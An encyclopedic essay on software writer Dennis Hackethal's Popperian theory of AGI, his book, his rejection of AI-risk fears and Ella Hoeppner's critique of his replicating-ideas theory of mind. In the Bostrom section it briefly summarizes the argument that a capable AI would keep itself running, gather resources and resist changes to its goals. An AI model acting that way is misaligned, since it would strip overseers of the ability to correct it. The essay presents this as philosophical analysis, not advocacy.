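# Dennis Hackethal: software developer and writer on Popper, Deutsch and artificial general intelligence

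## Hackethal's career and the philosophy behind the work

Dennis Hackethal is a software engineer who writes about the human mind and artificial general intelligence (AGI). Hackethal uses AGI to mean a program that creates new explanations as a person does, regardless of how it scores on set tasks. The work draws mainly on Karl Popper, the twentieth-century philosopher of science, and David Deutsch, a physicist who applied Popper's account of knowledge to computers and minds. Hackethal has published a book, *A Window on Intelligence* (2020); a theory that ideas copy themselves within a mind; and a series of checks on how other people quote their sources. The biographical facts are few, and nearly all of them come from Hackethal or acquaintances.

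The usual short biography of Hackethal comes from the notes to Christofer Lövgren's podcast, Do Explain. In an episode about the new book, Lövgren introduced him as "a software engineer and intelligence researcher in Silicon Valley" and as the host of a podcast on how to create AGI. The notes are undated, but the episode is probably from mid-2020, because the book was then on sale at Amazon, with other shops to follow, and Barnes & Noble dates its e-book edition to 28 June 2020. The same biography appears in Lövgren's notes to an earlier interview, *Why Worrying About AI Is Racist, with Dennis Hackethal*. The episode list of *Do Explain with Christofer Lövgren* (2019) dates that interview to 10 October 2019.

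Lövgren attaches no university or company to the title "intelligence researcher", so it describes a subject of study. The Barnes & Noble listing has "software engineer and philosopher" instead. Hackethal very likely wrote that description, since the listing gives Hackethal as the book's publisher and Hackethal posted the same text as the back-cover copy when announcing the book on the podcast. These sources place the career in Silicon Valley around 2019 and 2020, but none names an employer, a degree or the dates of a job.

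### Conjecture and criticism

Popper's position, critical rationalism, holds that knowledge grows by guessing and by criticising the guesses, never by proving or confirming them. *Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations* (2024) contrasts this with the older view of Francis Bacon, in which an inquirer first collects observations without bias and then generalises from them. For Popper, the inquirer starts with a bold conjecture and then devises a test that the conjecture could fail.

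Suppose someone tries to explain why summers are warm by conjecturing that the Earth is closer to the Sun in summer. A critic points out that the whole planet would then have summer at once, but July is winter in Australia. The conjecture fails, however many warm July days Europe has. A second conjecture is that the Earth's axis tilts, so that each hemisphere leans towards the Sun for half the year. This implies opposite seasons in the two hemispheres, so it passes the test that the first conjecture failed, and it stands until someone finds a fault in it. On Popper's view, passing the test does not prove the conjecture or even make it more probable.

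The asymmetry between refuting and confirming a theory comes from logic. If a theory implies an observation that fails to appear, either the theory or some other assumption in the derivation is false. A successful prediction doesn't prove the theory true, because false theories can have true consequences. For example, the theory that seasons depend on the Earth's distance from the Sun correctly predicted warm Julys in Europe.

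Popper rejected induction, the inference from observed cases to a general rule. *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience* (2020) explains why this matters for computing. Many AI methods learn from data in ways equivalent to Bayesian induction, in which each new observation raises or lowers the probability of a hypothesis. Some researchers go further and regard every AI system as an approximation to Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal that predicts by weighing all computable hypotheses and favouring the shorter ones. If Popper was right, people cannot acquire knowledge in any of these ways. Popper's critics have long replied that engineers rely on theories that have passed severe tests, and that it is hard to see why they should if passing a test lends a theory no support.

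Popper also left open how people come up with conjectures. He considered this a question for psychologists, since the truth of a conjecture does not depend on its source. But anyone who wants to program a mind has to answer it, because a machine needs conjectures before it can criticise them. Hackethal's theory of the mind is an attempt to explain where conjectures come from.

### What Deutsch adds

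Deutsch is best known in physics for the idea of a universal quantum computer. In a *Physics Today* review of Deutsch's 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, Barnum (2012) ranked that idea among the "major and lasting contributions to science". Hackethal keeps returning to this book.

One of Deutsch's additions to Popper is the stricter standard that a good explanation must be hard to vary, meaning that each part does some of the explaining and changing any part spoils the whole. Testability is not enough, because people can always adjust a vague conjecture after it fails a test. An astrologer whose forecast goes wrong, for example, swaps one component for another and carries on. Deutsch's example is again the seasons. In a Greek myth, winter comes from a goddess's grief at her daughter's absence. The story would account for winter equally well if the goddess were angry instead of grieving,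 or if she were a different goddess. The tilt of the Earth's axis is a harder explanation to vary, because without the tilt the seasons would almost vanish, and a different angle would change their strength. *Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations* states that precision makes a conjecture brittle in the face of contrary evidence, which is what a critic wants from it.

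Competent critics may disagree about whether an explanation is hard to vary, because they may differ on what counts as a change and on how much the altered version must still explain.

Hackethal applies the same standard to programming. The first chapter of *A Window on Intelligence* describes a problem as a conflict between ideas, such as the accuracy sailors needed from logarithm tables and the accuracy hand-made tables had. A programmer guesses at solutions, throws out the bad ones and keeps the best survivor, if there is one. A good program is then hard to vary in Deutsch's sense, meaning that few changes would make it better at its job and most would make it worse. The parallel is less convincing where Hackethal counts modularity, or building software from separable parts, as a special case of being hard to vary. Engineers like modules largely because they can replace one without disturbing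 the others.

Deutsch holds that people are universal explainers, meaning that they can in principle understand anything that can be understood. He bases part of his case on the theory of computation. A universal computer can simulate any physical process, and the brain's workings are a physical process, so a computer with the right program could do whatever a brain does. The philosopher John Searle objected that the computer is only the latest in a long line of metaphors for the brain, after gears, hydraulic pipes, steam engines and telephone exchanges. In a passage that Hackethal reproduces in *Quote check of David Deutsch's 'The Beginning of Infinity'* (2024), Deutsch answers that a computer, unlike a steam engine, is a universal simulator.

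If Deutsch is right about that, AGI is possible, but it doesn't follow that people can understand everything. A computer could also simulate a mouse's brain, and mice don't create explanations. The claim that people are universal explainers also depends on the conjecture that human creativity has no built-in limit on the explanations it can reach.

On this view, the missing piece is the program. *Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy, and implications for science* (2024) summarises Deutsch's position that specialised AI has huge potential and that AGI should be achievable, but only after a breakthrough in philosophy that answers some open Popperian questions. Deutsch wrote in 2012 that expecting an AGI without first understanding how it works "is like expecting skyscrapers to fly if ...". The reasoning depends on Deutsch's strong claim, which Hackethal quotes in *'Deutsch Explains' misquotes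 David Deutsch (4)* (2024), that conjecture and criticism is the only way of making progress. If so, a program that creates knowledge must conjecture and criticise, and a programmer who cannot explain how it would do this cannot write it.

Evolution produced human minds without any theory of knowledge, so having such a theory in advance cannot be strictly necessary for creating a mind. A defender of Deutsch can answer that evolution took billions of years and that nobody should plan on repeating it. That is a fair point about efficiency, but anyone who makes it concedes that search can produce a mind, and training a large model is also a kind of search.

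Deutsch has since restated the position in reply to a test that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed for a future GPT-8. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch holds that nobody can test for AGI the way they test software. He thinks human thinking consists mainly of choosing motivations, and that people show that they are general intelligences through their own histories. No benchmark result could refute this view. A follower of Popper might be uneasy about that, since a history is much harder to test than a score.

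### Hackethal and Deutsch's circle

By Hackethal's own account, Hackethal had direct contact with Deutsch. In a sentence from the acknowledgments of *A Window on Intelligence*, which Hackethal reproduced in full in *Elliot Temple misquotes 'A Window on Intelligence'* (2025), Hackethal thanks Deutsch for "tirelessly answering my many questions over the years" and names Deutsch's books among the book's inspirations. Hackethal also thanks three "friends and colleagues", Thatchaphol Saranurak, Bruce Nielson and Ella Hoeppner, for reading parts of the book before publication, criticising it and suggesting improvements.

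At least two of those readers were working on the same questions. Nielson hosts *The Theory of Anything* with Peter Johansen, a podcast that gives special attention to the search for AGI through Popper's theory of knowledge. Hoeppner appears in the notes to Hackethal's podcast episode *Theories of AGI* as a software engineer and independent AGI researcher with a rival theory. Lövgren shared their interest in Deutsch, whose outlook originally inspired *Do Explain with Christofer Lövgren* (2024). Hackethal was one of a loose group of people who read Deutsch closely and argued with one another, often on each other's podcasts.

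Deutsch's own part in this is less clear. He answered questions over several years, which suggests patience and perhaps interest, but the sentence credits the other three with reading the draft and doesn't indicate that Deutsch agreed with what Hackethal made of the answers. The booksellers' descriptions carry no endorsement from Deutsch either, and a self-publishing author would have had good reason to print one. The evidence supports little more than that Hackethal was a student of Deutsch's books who had access to their author.

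### The podcast, the blog and the Twitter account

Hackethal's podcast *Artificial Creativity* (2020) takes its name from chapter 7 of *The Beginning of Infinity*. In the podcast directory Podstatus, he describes its aim as understanding the mind with Popper's and Deutsch's ideas, and writes, "To build AGI, we need to reject neuroscience and narrow-AI research." Narrow AI means systems for particular tasks. In place of both fields, he wants an account of how knowledge arises, and then a program that is a universal explainer.

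The rejection of neuroscience makes sense if the mind is a program, since a program can run on many kinds of hardware. Examining transistors would reveal little about how a chess program picks its moves. But if, as Popper held, the source of a conjecture has no bearing on its truth, then a guess about the mind that comes from studying brains deserves the same hearing as any other. A Popperian can say at most that studying brains seems unlikely to produce good ideas about the mind.

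Hackethal's own view seems to have shifted a little. Episode 15, with Hoeppner, covers their disagreement over whether a theory of AGI needs replicators, things that cause copies of themselves to be made. In the notes, Hackethal also reports a change of mind, without saying in which direction, about how urgently people should pursue whole-brain emulation (reproducing a brain in software) alongside explaining creativity. Hackethal also writes there that "maybe a handful of people in the world" were working on AGI with an approach that nobody had refuted, and that Hoeppner was one of them.

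Podstatus lists 23 episodes of Hackethal's podcast *Artificial Creativity* and gives it a "Published" date of 19 November 2020, which is most likely the date of the newest episode. The podcast began earlier, since Lövgren's notes to the interview of October 2019 already mention it, and Hackethal announced the book in episode 13, around the summer of 2020. Podstatus also gives *Do Explain* a "Published" date of 21 November 2024, though that podcast had been running since October 2019. Ten episodes of *Artificial Creativity* between the book's release and mid-November 2020 come to about two a month, the same rate given by a second directory, Rephonic, whose undated entry also lists 23 episodes.

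The show was small, with 15 ratings on Rephonic and an average of 4.7 out of 5. It came to cover subjects well beyond AGI. The latest episodes listed there include a commentary on a debate between Richard Dawkins and Bret Weinstein, an analysis of Elon Musk's presentation of the brain-implant company Neuralink, and an interview with Nick Hudson, co-founder of a South African organisation that analyses pandemic data.

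An undated entry in the directory of Ghost, a publishing platform, lists *Liberty Through Reason* as Hackethal's new blog on rationality, freedom, education and other topics. Hackethal used the Twitter account @dchackethal, which Lövgren's notes to both interviews give as the place to find Hackethal online.

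## "A Window on Intelligence" and its case against fear of AGI

Hackethal announced *A Window on Intelligence* as a book for the general reader. The back cover contrasts the power of the human mind with the state of AGI research, in which, he writes, "we have made no progress". He blames mistakes that researchers keep making and proposes his own research program. It draws on the theory of evolution and on epistemology, the study of how people come to know things, and treats software engineering and reasoning as one subject.

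The ten chapters begin with the origin of computer programs and go on to knowledge, universality and creativity. Chapter 7 covers current intelligence research, and chapter 8 covers its ethics and dangers. The last two chapters are about psychotherapy and living among the stars.

### Programming as a form of reasoning

For Hackethal, computing means using physical objects to represent abstract ones, as children do when they count on their fingers. Like Deutsch, he holds that a universal computer can simulate any physical process. He argues that simulating a process isn't faking it, because the information processing is the same. He also holds that all thinking is computation. Together these claims imply that a simulated mind would be a real mind.

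Hackethal overstates when he writes that the possible programs correspond one-to-one with the possible motions of anything. Programs are finite strings of symbols, so in principle someone could number them all. If space is continuous, even a single particle has too many possible paths to number this way. The error doesn't undermine his argument, which requires only that programs can simulate motions to any desired accuracy, as Hackethal also claims.

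Hackethal's argument for joining software engineering to reason starts by defining a problem as a conflict between ideas. He argues that reality contains no such conflicts, so at least one of the ideas must be false, and solving the problem therefore corrects a mistake about the world. Programmers do this by conjecture and criticism, as Popper thought scientists do. Hackethal concludes that programming is part of the old project of understanding reality, which he considers unique to people, and that good programs contain truth as well as being useful.

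This works better for science than for most software. Two theories that predict different positions for a planet can't both be right. But in Hackethal's example of the logarithm tables, the English inventor Charles Babbage wanted better tables because errors in the existing ones were causing sailors' deaths. It was true both that the tables were bad and that Babbage wanted better ones. A wish doesn't describe the world, so it can't be false in the way a theory can. Hackethal could look for a hidden false belief, perhaps that hand calculation was the best anyone could do, but that is a different conflict from the one he describes.

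Hackethal considers the programmer's trial and error to be literally evolution. If creativity is an evolutionary process, someone who wants to build an AGI has to write a program in which that process runs. An ordinary program is only a product of the process, as a wing is a product of biological evolution, and improving a wing doesn't bring it any closer to being evolution. This would explain how Hackethal could see no progress toward AGI in decades of improving software. He proposes his own account of the process, the neo-Darwinian theory of the mind, in which ideas copy themselves and compete. He says the book is one of two places where he has explained the theory.

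Part of the diagnosis is uncontroversial. Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction to the field last updated in February 2026, writes that AI began with the goal of a thinking machine and that several ambitious projects with that goal all failed. But a project can fail to reach its goal and still bring it closer, and Hackethal's claim does not allow for this.

The book has few known responses, mostly from people who share its philosophy. Lövgren devoted a podcast episode to it. *Some Criticisms of the Neo-Darwinian Theory of the Mind* (2021) is favorable toward critical rationalist work on AGI but rejects Hackethal's theory, both as a way to build an AGI and as an account of how human intelligence evolved.

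### Animals and psychotherapy

The notes to the Do Explain interview about the book list "why animals aren't intelligent or conscious" among the topics. Hackethal gives his reasons in undated comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he writes that animals lack a "critical ability" and that sentience, the capacity to feel, comes from this ability alone. He seems to mean the ability to criticise ideas, since he contrasts being critical with running through automated routines. Following Deutsch, he thinks that a creature either has the ability or lacks it, and that stags and stag beetles both lack it. He adds that the right programming could make both sentient, though doing so would presumably be highly immoral.

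By this reasoning, an AGI would have feelings because it could criticise, and a chess program would have none, however well it played. But someone in severe pain may be unable to criticise anything and still feel the pain. Hackethal can answer that a person only needs to have the ability, not to be using it, but he would then need to explain why an unused ability should produce a feeling.

Hackethal doesn't expect science to settle the matter. He quotes a passage in which Deutsch describes two late-1990s studies of hunted stags. The zoologists Patrick Bateson and Elizabeth Bradshaw reported that the stags suffered, based on measurements such as blood enzyme levels. The veterinary physiologist Roger Harris then concluded that the levels were similar to those of a person enjoying a sport such as football. Deutsch argues that neither study could show whether the stags felt anything, because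 nobody has a theory that connects such measurements with feelings. Hackethal writes that he wouldn't accept an experiment of this kind even if it favoured his view.

Yet he also appeals to behaviour. He writes that animals repeatedly act in ways utterly unlike humans, and that the rare similarities appear when people are acting automatically, as in sleepwalking. He says he has documented extensive evidence of animals behaving like robots. But if we can't detect feelings by measurement without a theory of feelings, we can't rule them out from behaviour without one either. The robotic behaviour is a fair answer to people who infer feelings from how human an animal looks, but it doesn't settle whether animals have feelings.

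Another forum user called Hackethal's view "an awfully big bet" that would need extremely high confidence to justify it. Hackethal replied that he doesn't assign degrees of confidence to ideas, and that he holds the view because he knows of no criticism he hasn't addressed. He compared the worry to Pascal's wager, in which a sufficiently terrible punishment for disbelief outweighs any doubt that God exists. He argued that the same reasoning would oblige people to stop stepping on rocks and playing violent video games, in case rocks or game characters suffer.

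That is a good reply to anyone who relies on a tiny chance of enormous suffering. The usual case for animals is stronger because dogs, unlike rocks, share ancestors and much of their nervous system with people. Hackethal says he has answered those arguments elsewhere. Even so, people can allow for error without calculating a probability, as a builder does by making a beam thicker than the design requires.

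Hackethal writes that if animals are sentient, harming them is immoral, and he rejects exceptions made for convenience. If he is right that they aren't, animal suffering may be a "non issue", and animals matter morally only through their value to people, for example as pets or food. He again defended the view that animals aren't sentient in Do Explain's *Sentience, with Walter Veit, Dennis Hackethal, and Matt Guttman*, where Veit, a philosopher who works on animal minds, argued that they are. They also discussed whether consciousness evolved gradually or appeared in a single jump, which Hackethal's view requires because the ability it rests on is all-or-nothing.

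The interview about the book also covered "psychotherapy as a software engineering problem". Premises in the first chapter would lead to this view. If all thinking is computation, and problems are conflicts between ideas, then at least some distress is a conflict in the mind's software. Therapy would consist of finding the conflicting ideas and guessing at better ones. The title of chapter 6, "All People Are Software Engineers", suggests that Hackethal would have patients do much of this work themselves.

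The comparison has limits. A programmer can usually read the code and undo a bad change, but patients have no such access to their own minds. Some low moods also have bodily causes that a new idea won't cure, such as an underactive thyroid. Hackethal's broader claim that people can solve every soluble problem by writing the right software faces a similar objection, because a program can work out how to grow more food, but the food still has to be grown.

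### The verdict on Nick Bostrom

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularized the idea that AI could destroy humanity. In *A Window on Intelligence*, Hackethal calls Bostrom "another slave of static functions" and attributes the tone of *Superintelligence* to this. Hackethal describes that book as a "nauseatingly pessimistic attempt to snuff out AGI" before anyone has built one.

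Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms people in nearly every field. One of his premises is the orthogonality thesis, which Armstrong states in *General Purpose Intelligence* as the independence of artificial agents' final goals from their levels of intelligence. *Superintelligence 9*, a post from an online reading group, places the thesis at the start of the book's seventh chapter. If the thesis is right, a very capable machine might pursue a goal that people would find worthless. Bostrom adds that almost any goal gives an agent reasons to keep running, to gather resources and to stop others from changing the goal. A machine far more capable than people could do these things at their expense, and people might not get a second chance to correct it. He argues that this danger is serious enough for people to work out how to control such a machine before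 they build one, though he doesn't claim that the outcome is certain.

Hackethal's charge that Bostrom wants to snuff out AGI has some basis. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, a review article with the same main title as Bostrom's book, reads Bostrom as favouring heavy regulation, and perhaps restricting advanced AI development to a small set of government-approved researchers. But restricting who may build AGI is different from preventing it. Bostrom also spends much of his book on how to give a superintelligence good goals, which suggests that he doesn't want to rule out ever building one.

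Hackethal's remark suggests a cause for Bostrom's pessimism but doesn't address his premises. A follower of Popper should notice this weakness, since the truth of an idea doesn't depend on its source. Bostrom could be a slave of static functions, whatever exactly Hackethal means by that, and still be right about the danger.

Hackethal had apparently raised a moral objection the year before, in an October 2019 interview with Lövgren titled *Why Worrying About AI Is Racist*. The topics included AI risk and the difference between AI and AGI. The title suggests the argument that an AGI would be a person, and that fearing it for being a machine means judging a person by what they are made of. If that is the argument, it succeeds against anyone who distrusts machines just for being machines. But Bostrom worries about great power combined with unknown goals. People guard against that combination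 in one another too, for example by limiting a president's power in a constitution, and doing so isn't prejudice.

Hackethal's philosophy suggests a better reply. If an AGI creates knowledge by criticising ideas, and its goals are among its ideas, then it can criticise its goals. A mind that could never ask whether its one goal was worth having wouldn't be a universal explainer, even if it understood physics better than any human. So an AGI in Hackethal's sense would not be stuck with the goal it started with.

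Armstrong defends a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. One example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that predicts by Solomonoff induction and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. A critical rationalist may reject the example, since Popper denied that knowledge comes from induction. But Armstrong argues that such agents are also physically possible. Even if they aren't, the reply that an agent could criticise its goals is incomplete, because the agent might still keep a goal or replace it with one that is no better for people. Humans are universal explainers on Deutsch's account, and some have devoted their lives to conquest.

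### Testing the claim of no progress

Hackethal's statements about AI risk that have a date are from 2019 and 2020, before chatbots built on large language models became widely used. How he would judge the systems of 2026 can only be inferred from his criterion, the creation of new explanations. The claim of no progress would plainly be out of date if the measure were success at tasks, so the interesting cases are those in which an AI system produces something that looks like an explanation.

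Mathematics offers a way to tell the two apart. If an AI system refutes a conjecture about whole numbers by trying one number after another until it finds an exception, it has a correct answer but no explanation. This method doesn't work for conjectures where checking even one counterexample would mean ruling out infinitely many possibilities. To refute one of those, the system has to construct a counterexample and prove that it works.

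Besides a correct answer, a proof of this kind has to give a reason that rules out all the possibilities at once, and a careless change to the construction or the reasoning could let one back in. This is close to what Deutsch means by "hard to vary". Refuting a general conjecture with a counterexample is also the kind of step Popper prized most.

Hackethal could still deny that such a system creates explanations in the way a person does, because people would have posed the problem and, for him, creativity begins with problems. But human mathematicians also spend much of their careers on problems that other people posed. He could also object that even a hundred proofs wouldn't show that a system could understand everything that can be understood. This objection is stronger, because universality is a claim about every subject, not only mathematics.

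The book's argument would be harder to defend if a language model found a new algorithm than if it found a new proof, because Hackethal's first chapter is about programs. An example would be a faster method, found without human help, for a problem that programmers had worked on for years.

Hackethal wrote that programming is an effort to create explanatory knowledge, that only people create such knowledge, and that every program originates in a programmer's creativity. If he credited the model with the algorithm, a machine would have done something he reserved for people. He might instead credit the engineers who built the model and the people whose writing it was trained on, but none of them would have known the algorithm. His remaining option would be to treat the model like biological evolution, which produces well-adapted designs without explaining anything. That is consistent with his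 criterion, but he would have to give up the claim that finding a good new algorithm takes a person's creativity.

A system that falls short of universality can still be progress toward it, just as half a bridge is progress if it points the right way. So the claim of no progress doesn't follow from the view that universality is all-or-nothing. Hackethal would dispute that language models point the right way. In 2020 he could cite the lack of any program that produced new explanations. Faced with a system that produced new proofs or algorithms of this kind, he would have to show that they don't count as explanations, or that the method behind them can't extend to other subjects.

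Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on how that dispute turns out. He defined superintelligence by performance, so a system that outperformed people in every field without explaining anything would still qualify. It might be the more dangerous kind, because it would be unable to criticise its own goals, and the best reply to Bostrom relies on the ability to do so.

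## The theory that ideas copy themselves within a mind

Popper left open the question of where conjectures come from. Hackethal's answer is the neo-Darwinian theory of the mind, in which ideas copy themselves and compete within one person's mind, much as genes do in a population. Hackethal says he explained the theory in the book and in the Do Explain interview. He also wrote an article about it for Conjecture Magazine.

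This account of the theory's steps comes largely from a critic's summary in *Some Criticisms of the Neo-Darwinian Theory of the Mind*, an unsigned post dated 20 January 2021. The critic is evidently Ella Hoeppner, the AGI researcher who debated Hackethal on his podcast, because the writer mentions having raised one of the objections with him before and quotes an answer in which he attributes it to Hoeppner. She knew the theory well, but a critic's summary may leave out its best parts.

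### From copying to creativity

Hackethal's reading list for the podcast episode with Hoeppner includes *The Selfish Gene*, in which Richard Dawkins describes evolution as a competition between genes and coins the word "meme" for an idea that spreads from person to person. In Hackethal's theory, ideas compete within one person's mind. He means the theory as a low-level explanation, so reasoning should emerge from the copying of ideas as animals emerged from the competition between genes.

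The process begins with ideas that cause the mind to make copies of them. Most copies are exact, but occasionally one differs slightly. The altered copy is a new idea, or in Popper's terms a conjecture, and it can replicate too. Ideas that replicate well become common, and the others dwindle. In biology, this kind of process produced eyes and wings without a designer. Hackethal expects it to produce new knowledge in a mind.

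A faulty copy of someone's idea of how to tie a knot might add an extra turn. If the new knot holds better, and if holding better makes the idea replicate more, the new version takes over. The second condition is harder to meet. A tune stuck in someone's head may replicate well without being true or useful. A gene for a better wing leaves more copies because the bird that carries it tends to have more chicks. Hackethal needs a similar link between how good an idea is and how much it replicates, but Hoeppner's summary doesn't describe one.

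Hackethal also uses the theory to explain how people became intelligent. In Hoeppner's summary, the minds of some pre-human species contained ideas that stayed much the same throughout an animal's life. Then a genetic mutation allowed one or more of those ideas to replicate. Competition among different replicators eventually gave rise to general intelligence. The notes for Do Explain list "the biological evolution of intelligence" among the topics of the interview, so Hackethal may have given the same explanation there.

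This origin seems to fit his view that a creature either has the ability to criticise or lacks it, since an idea either replicates or doesn't. But the word "eventually" allows for a sudden mutation followed by a long period in which ideas replicated before any animal was intelligent, so intelligence could have developed gradually.

### Copies or counters

Hoeppner objects that the copies waste memory, because an exact copy takes up space and adds no information. She proposes storing each idea once and attaching a whole number to it, which she calls its weight. Whenever the idea would have replicated, the mind adds one to the number. She argues that such a mind would behave exactly like the one Hackethal describes.

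If a mind has three ideas with 8, 4 and 1 copies, Hackethal's version stores 13 items, while Hoeppner's stores 3 items and 3 counters set to 8, 4 and 1. If each idea takes 1,000 bits and each counter takes 4, the totals are 13,000 bits and 3,012 bits. The gap widens with more copies, because doubling the copies of an idea doubles its storage in Hackethal's version but adds only one bit to its counter in Hoeppner's. At 8,000 copies, a single idea would take 8 million bits in Hackethal's version and 1,013 in Hoeppner's.

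Hoeppner asserts that the two versions are equivalent without working it through. The following test is neither hers nor Hackethal's.

A counter that reads 8 can stand for eight copies only if they are identical. When a copy comes out altered, the mind has to store a fourth idea with its own counter, set to 1. That takes little extra storage as long as errors are rare. If all 13 copies differed, Hoeppner's version would store 13 ideas too, plus a counter for each. The copies must also be interchangeable in every other way that matters. If they sat in different parts of the brain and each affected only its neighbours, one number couldn't record where they all were. In Hoeppner's version, destroying a single stored item would wipe out an idea that has seven spare copies in Hackethal's.

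New variants must also arise in proportion to the counters. If all 13 copies are equally likely to replicate next, the most common idea has an 8 in 13 chance of being copied and the rarest has a 1 in 13 chance. If the mind instead picked among the three stored ideas with equal chances, the rarest would produce variants more than four times as often as it should, and the two minds would increasingly differ. A programmer can prevent this by having the mind draw a random number from 1 to 13 and copy the most common idea on 1 to 8, the next on 9 to 12 and the rarest on 13. With one error per hundred copies and the counts held fixed, 1,300 rounds of copying would then produce about 8 variants of the most common idea, 4 of the next and 1 of the rarest in either mind.

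Hoeppner's description also leaves out that the ideas compete for memory, the same space she considers wasted on copies. If memory has room for only 13 items, a new copy of the most common idea must replace something, and the rarest idea may die out. Counters take up so little room that all three could keep rising without pushing anything out. To restore the competition, the programmer would have to lower one counter whenever another rises and delete an idea when its counter reaches zero, but Hoeppner mentions only adding to the counters.

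With those repairs the two versions would behave alike on average, and a programmer who wanted to build the theory should choose the one that needs fewer computing resources. But this doesn't show that brains use counters. Population geneticists describe a gene pool by the frequency of each gene, which is much like Hoeppner's weights, and the genes still replicate.

### Hackethal's reply

The reply that Hoeppner quotes comes from Hackethal's article, which he wrote before her post. He says he is agnostic about whether evolution needs replication, but he thinks that with replication in a mind "we can explain a great many things" that would otherwise be harder or impossible to explain.

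He was answering a broader claim than the one about memory. Hoeppner had cited Donald Campbell, a psychologist who described the growth of knowledge as an evolutionary process, to argue that variation and selective retention are enough. On this view, something has to generate variants and something has to keep the good ones, but the variants needn't cause their own copying.

One of Campbell's examples, the Logic Theorist, shows what this could look like. It was an early program that searched for proofs, and *Blind Variation as Heuristics that May Fail?* (2020), a post on the same site as the critique, discusses his remarks on it. One of the program's rules kept any change that made a statement more similar to the desired result and discarded any that made it less similar. The program then tried further variations on what it had kept, but the statements themselves did nothing to bring about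 their own copying.

The post is a reply to Bruce Nielson, an early reader of Hackethal's book, about which part of this process Campbell would call blind. Nielson applies the word to the rule itself, because the rule might be wrong and miss roundabout solutions. Hoeppner, evidently the author again, applies it only to the search among the options the rule leaves open. On her reading, the rule uses knowledge someone already had, so it can't explain a discovery. Campbell's example supports her against Hackethal on either reading, because the program generates variations and selects among them without replicators.

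Hackethal's agnosticism is reasonable to a point, since replication could be how minds actually work even if other mechanisms could do the same job. Hoeppner answers that her counters would explain everything his replicators explain, just as well and just as easily. To refute her, Hackethal would need some fact about minds that depends on having separate copies. The passage she quotes contains no such fact. He might point to the survival of memories after brain damage, or to several copies of an idea working on different problems at once.

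Replication might also help with a difficulty in Hoeppner's own theory of AGI. *CTP Theory* (2019), an early account of it on the same site, leaves open why a mind uses some theories more than others, such as theories about speaking more than those about calculus. If every copy is equally likely to act, ideas with more copies act more often, and the mind needs no separate mechanism for choosing. Counters could have the same effect. Neither copies nor counters explain the post's other example, that people use their theories about driving constantly while driving and hardly ever otherwise. The number of copies would have to rise sharply whenever someone got into a car to drive.

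Hackethal's quoted reply is only about whether to include replication. It doesn't touch Hoeppner's objections about the origin of intelligence and about criticism.

### The first idea to replicate

Hoeppner doubts that the mutation in Hackethal's origin story would have lasted. A brain that had never held replicating ideas would be unlikely to have free memory for them, so the copies would take space from other ideas, which she compares to "a form of brain cancer". This would almost certainly harm the animal, and natural selection would remove the mutation.

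If a brain has room for 1,000 ideas, all of it in use, and one idea starts to double, then after nine doublings that idea has 512 copies and has displaced 511 other ideas. A tenth doubling would need more room than the brain has. An animal would probably not survive long if another copy of how to crack a nut displaced its knowledge of what a leopard looks like.

Hackethal could reply that this assumes fast and unchecked copying. If the copying were slow, or if the brain soon forgot surplus copies, the harm might be slight. Transposons, stretches of DNA that can insert copies of themselves elsewhere in the genome, are a partial precedent. They can cause disease, yet their remains make up a large part of the human genome, and cells have evolved ways of suppressing them. So a new replicator doesn't have to kill its host. But Hackethal's theory also requires that the replicating ideas persisted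 until their competition produced something useful, and Hoeppner's summary gives no reason why they would.

Hoeppner's objection fits poorly with her claim that counters and copies are equivalent. If copies crowd out useful ideas and counters don't, a mind with copies behaves differently from one with counters. She could restrict the equivalence to minds with plenty of spare memory. Or she could make the counters compete for a fixed total, but then they would crowd out useful ideas too.

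Even counters that never push an idea out of memory could be dangerous. If an idea's weight determined how often it acts, one idea with a weight of 1,024, among 999 others with a weight of 1, would act slightly more than half the time. The animal would still know what a leopard looks like, but it would spend most of its time looking for nuts.

### Where criticism would come from

Hoeppner's most serious objection, which also applies to her own version with counters, is that copying errors can supply a mind with conjectures but don't explain how it criticises them. *The Current State of CTP Theory* (2020), a later account of her rival theory, quotes Popper's remark that "criticism invariably consists in pointing out some contradiction". Hoeppner accepts that replicating ideas might come to seek out and resolve contradictions, but she sees no explanation of how this would happen or why selection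 would favour it.

Her posts on CTP theory (short for "claim", "theory" and "problem") show how hard it can be to find a contradiction. "My cat is calico" and "My cat is male" conflict only for someone who also knows that all calico cats are female and that a female cat isn't male. A mind has to derive "My cat is female" from "My cat is calico", derive "My cat is not male" from that, and then notice the contradiction. If the calico idea has 8 copies and the male idea has 4, those numbers don't bring the two ideas together, and both can go on replicating for years.

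Ideas can lose the competition for reasons unrelated to error. For example, a long, accurate explanation might replicate less well than a short slogan. This weakens one possible defense of Hackethal, that the competition is itself a form of criticism because bad ideas die out.

The defender might do better to argue that an idea which exposes a contradiction in a rival takes over the space its rival occupied. Critical ideas would then spread, providing the selection pressure that Hoeppner finds missing. But the same pressure would favour any idea that eliminates its rivals, even true ones. The defender would still have to explain why exposing real contradictions should be the most successful way to eliminate rivals.

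Hackethal denies that animals are sentient because he thinks they lack the ability to criticize. In his origin story, the mutation that let ideas replicate set people's ancestors apart from other animals. If replication doesn't lead to criticism, the story fails to explain the difference his view of animals depends on.

Hoeppner's own theory starts with criticism. She assumes that a mind has a built-in ability to detect direct contradictions, such as "X is true" and "X is false". In a computer, the two ideas could be bit strings that differ only in the first bit. Some ideas also work as functions, so putting "My cat is calico" into "All calico cats are female" gives "My cat is female". The mind keeps deriving new ideas this way, compares each with the ones it already has, and records where each came from. When two ideas clash, it traces them back to the original conjectures and changes at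 least one of those, because if it only deleted a clashing idea, it could derive that idea again.

The mind she described could now resolve any contradiction by discarding an idea. She points out that astronomers who found that Mercury didn't move as Newton's theory predicted would have dropped the theory without replacing it. So she added "requirements", which are things the mind wants its ideas to provide, such as an explanation of how the planets move. The mind could then give up Newton's theory only when it had a replacement that met the same requirements, as Einstein's general relativity did.

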